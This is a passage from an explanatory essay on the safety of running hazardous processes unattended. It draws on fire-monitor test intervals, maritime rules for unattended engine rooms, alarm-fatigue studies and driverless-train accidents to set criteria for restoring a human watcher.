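If a fire costs $2 million, moving from yearly to weekly tests saves about $48,500 a year in expected losses. The 51 extra tests are worthwhile if each costs less than about $950. Daily tests would save only about $800 more a year, so they would have to be automatic or almost free.

The formula holds only if each test checks for every possible hidden failure. Pressing a button that sounds the siren doesn't show whether the sensor can detect heat. Suppose a weekly test misses 10% of hidden failures. Those failures happen about once a century, but each lasts until somebody replaces the monitor. With a replacement every ten years, they alone disable the monitor for 0.01 × 10 / 2, or 5%, of the time, the same downtime as with a complete test only once a year. IMO therefore asks for realistic tests of a newly installed fire-detection system, using simulated smoke or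 flames while the engines and ventilation run under different conditions. The factory could similarly plant faults that test everything from the sensor to the power switch.

When a factory has two devices, testing them at different times reduces the chance that both are dead at once. If it tests both on the same day, both are most likely to be dead just before the next test. If each device has a hidden failure once every ten years on average and is tested yearly, the chance that both are dead averages 0.33% with same-day tests and 0.21% with tests six months apart. Having different people do the tests also makes it less likely that one person will make the same mistake on both.

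A *heartbeat*, a signal the monitor sends at regular intervals, can reveal some failures much sooner. For example, the monitor could send one every ten seconds, and a separate timer could cut the heater's power after three missed signals. A crashed monitor would then leave the heater unprotected for about half a minute instead of until the next test. But a heartbeat may show only that the program is running, even if the sensor has fallen off. The heartbeat is more useful if the monitor sends it only after receiving a fresh and plausible temperature reading. The factory would still need full tests to catch sensors that give plausible but wrong readings.

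IMO's *Code on Alerts and Indicators, 2009* applies the same idea to ships. A fault in a detection circuit should set off an alarm, as far as practicable. Required alarms should also work independently of the control system, or have equivalent redundancy, so that a control system failure doesn't disable the alarm meant to report it.

Stopping the process when the monitor fails makes sense only if stopping is safe. For boilers on some smaller ships, Justice Canada's *Remote Control and Monitoring Systems in Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces* requires the fuel to shut off if the monitoring equipment fails. Main engines need different treatment because a ship without propulsion may drift into danger. If their remote control fails, an alarm must sound, but the propeller normally keeps its speed and direction until an engineer takes over locally. The propulsion system shuts down automatically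 only for faults that could lead to serious damage, complete breakdown or an explosion.

### Leaving a ship's engine room

Engine-room automation began in the late 1960s and made some engine-room staff unnecessary, according to the National Academies' *Crew Size and Maritime Safety*. Engineers on many ships now inspect the machinery during the day and sleep at night while alarms monitor it.

A ship must meet an international safety rule before its machinery spaces may be left unattended. DNV's *Unattended machinery spaces* quotes the rule, which requires safety "equivalent to that of a ship having the machinery spaces manned" and documentary evidence that the ship is fit for unattended operation. The IMO also asks for proof during the ship's initial operation that essential equipment is reliable and likely to remain so. Engineers must be able to control the machinery by hand if the automation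 fails.

The checks continue after approval. DNV's surveyors visit every year but can't test every sensor, so they rely on the crew's records of periodic tests to decide what to examine. Canada requires manuals that specify how often to run each test and how to run it without leaving an alarm disabled.

The rules also specify who must be reachable. On Canadian ships, a selector switch must connect the alarm to at least one engineer's cabin at all times. Under the 2009 IMO code, if nobody acknowledges a machinery alarm in the engine room or control room within a set time of at most five minutes, another alarm summons the engineers. That limit covers only acknowledgement, not repair, and would use up half of the factory's ten minutes. If an engineer who goes in alone doesn't reset a personnel alarm at least every 30 minutes, it alerts the bridge or the officers' quarters.

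A case from MPA Singapore's *Engine Room Fire* shows how little time there may be to respond. An engineer on a container ship made his usual patrol at 10 p.m. and went to bed. An alarm woke him three hours later, and the fire alarm sounded before he had left his cabin. His patrol would not have caught a fault that developed afterwards, but he could reach the engine room quickly because he lived on board.

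The safety record doesn't show whether an unattended engine room is as safe as a watched one. National Academies' *Safety Experience with Smaller Crews*, written around 1990, found that casualties and injuries had generally fallen over 20 years, but the databases didn't readily show how many people had been aboard each ship. MarineLink's *Study Finds No Causal Link Between Crew Size And Maritime Safety* reports that typical new American ships had 20 to 24 crew, compared with about 45 thirty years earlier. Failing to find a link between crew size and safety is weak evidence that smaller crews are safe when the data can't separate the effects of crew size from those of better equipment. Crew size also depends on much more than whether someone is in the engine room.

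In *An Analysis on Casualties in Ship Operation*, Tamaki, Kurosu and colleagues (1978) studied machinery failures over 1,029 ship-years. Human senses detected 54% of the abnormal conditions that led to a ship stopping, and instruments 46%. The share missed without a crew could be lower than 54%, because instruments might have found some of those conditions later, and modern sensors are better.

More recent fire figures don't isolate the effect of unattended operation either. DNV's *Engine room fires* reports a sharp rise in fires on container ships between 2019 and 2021, and preliminary global figures for 2022 and 2023 remained at the 2021 level. DNV links the rise to dirty engine rooms, missing insulation and unscreened oil pipes. A ship with good alarms can therefore still become more dangerous if its crew or owner neglects fire prevention.

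Backups may also fail during an emergency. In 2021, fuel leaked from a hose on the cargo ship *Finnmaster* and ignited on a hot surface. The ship lost its main power and propulsion within four minutes, according to The Maritime Executive's *MAIB Cites Mechanical Failures, Modifications and Crew Response to Fire*. Nautilus Federation's *MAIB calls for global fire safety overhaul after Finnmaster cargo vessel blaze* (2025) reports that the emergency generator's circuit breaker then malfunctioned, leaving critical systems without power. Tugs brought the ship back to port, and nobody was hurt.

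Alarms can also leave engineers supervising the machinery at night when they should be resting. Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* (2025) analysed more than 40 million events from 11 ships. On ships with unattended engine rooms, alarms interrupted about 63% of rest periods between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* adds that overwhelmed crews sometimes physically bypass alarm circuits, which creates the kind of silent failure that testing should prevent. Fixing a few alarms may help considerably. The ten most frequent alarms caused nearly 39% of the total on average, and work on them at one cruise ship cut its alarms by 21% in the first week.

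### Trains without drivers

Driverless trains have carried passengers since the early 1980s, when lines opened in Kobe, Japan, and Lille, France. A driver does more than control the speed, so on these trains equipment or other staff have to keep people off the track, check the doors and respond to smoke or a sick passenger. Many driverless lines have platform doors that open only when a train is in position. Passengers can speak to the control centre, whose staff can send help. Help has to reach passengers in a smoky tunnel sooner than those in a train stopped at a platform.

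Serious accidents on driverless metro lines have been uncommon, but comparing these lines with ordinary metros could exaggerate the benefit of removing the driver. Driverless lines are often newer and often have platform doors, which prevent falls whether or not a driver is aboard.

A small undetected fault can make an automated system fail, as happened in Yokohama, Japan, in 2019. A driverless train left a terminus in the wrong direction and ran about 25 metres into a buffer stop, injuring more than a dozen people. A broken wire had kept the command to change direction from reaching the motors, but the control system did not detect the break and let the train depart. The operator was able to reopen the line within days with drivers aboard because the trains still had manual controls and the company had people who could drive them. Driverless operation resumed about three months later.

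### When to bring the watcher back

The factory should decide in advance what would end its permission to run unattended. Otherwise, the person deciding at midnight will have an incentive to treat each problem as an exception. Vara, for example, plans to return screening sites to human reading when performance moves outside set limits.

The limits should cover unusually few alarms as well as unusually many. The factory normally gets about 20 false alarms a year. A healthy monitor would exceed 30 in only about 1% of years, so a higher count would justify an investigation. Three months with no false alarms would also be suspicious, because a healthy monitor would be that quiet less than 1% of the time. The monitor might have lost a sensor or been disconnected.

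A missed test fault needs a stricter response. If the factory plants one fault a week, a monitor that misses 1% of faults will miss at least one in about 41% of years, so a single miss doesn't prove that the monitor has become worse. But watching every run for five days while someone looks for the cause would cost only about $2,000, and the factory would have to do this only about once every two years if the monitor's miss rate were still 1%.

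Permission to run unattended should end automatically when a test is overdue, because the chance of a hidden failure keeps rising. It should also end if someone bypasses an alarm or records a test without doing it. After a change to the heater, the material, the batch size or the monitor's software, the factory should suspend unattended runs until somebody has checked that the old evidence still applies. On the *Finnmaster*, the leaking hose was part of an unapproved modification. The same rule should cover changes outside the process. If a neighbour starts storing chemicals by the wall, a fire that would have cost $2 million could cost $200 million, even if the monitor performs as well as before.

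One named person should have the authority to bring back a human watcher immediately, without asking the production manager, and a deputy should have the same authority when she is away. Her bonus shouldn't depend on the number of completed runs. She also needs people to call on, which is why the IMO wants ships to keep enough crew to resume watching. If the factory can't find a trained watcher at short notice, it should leave the heater off and lose the $1,500 profit on each cancelled run.
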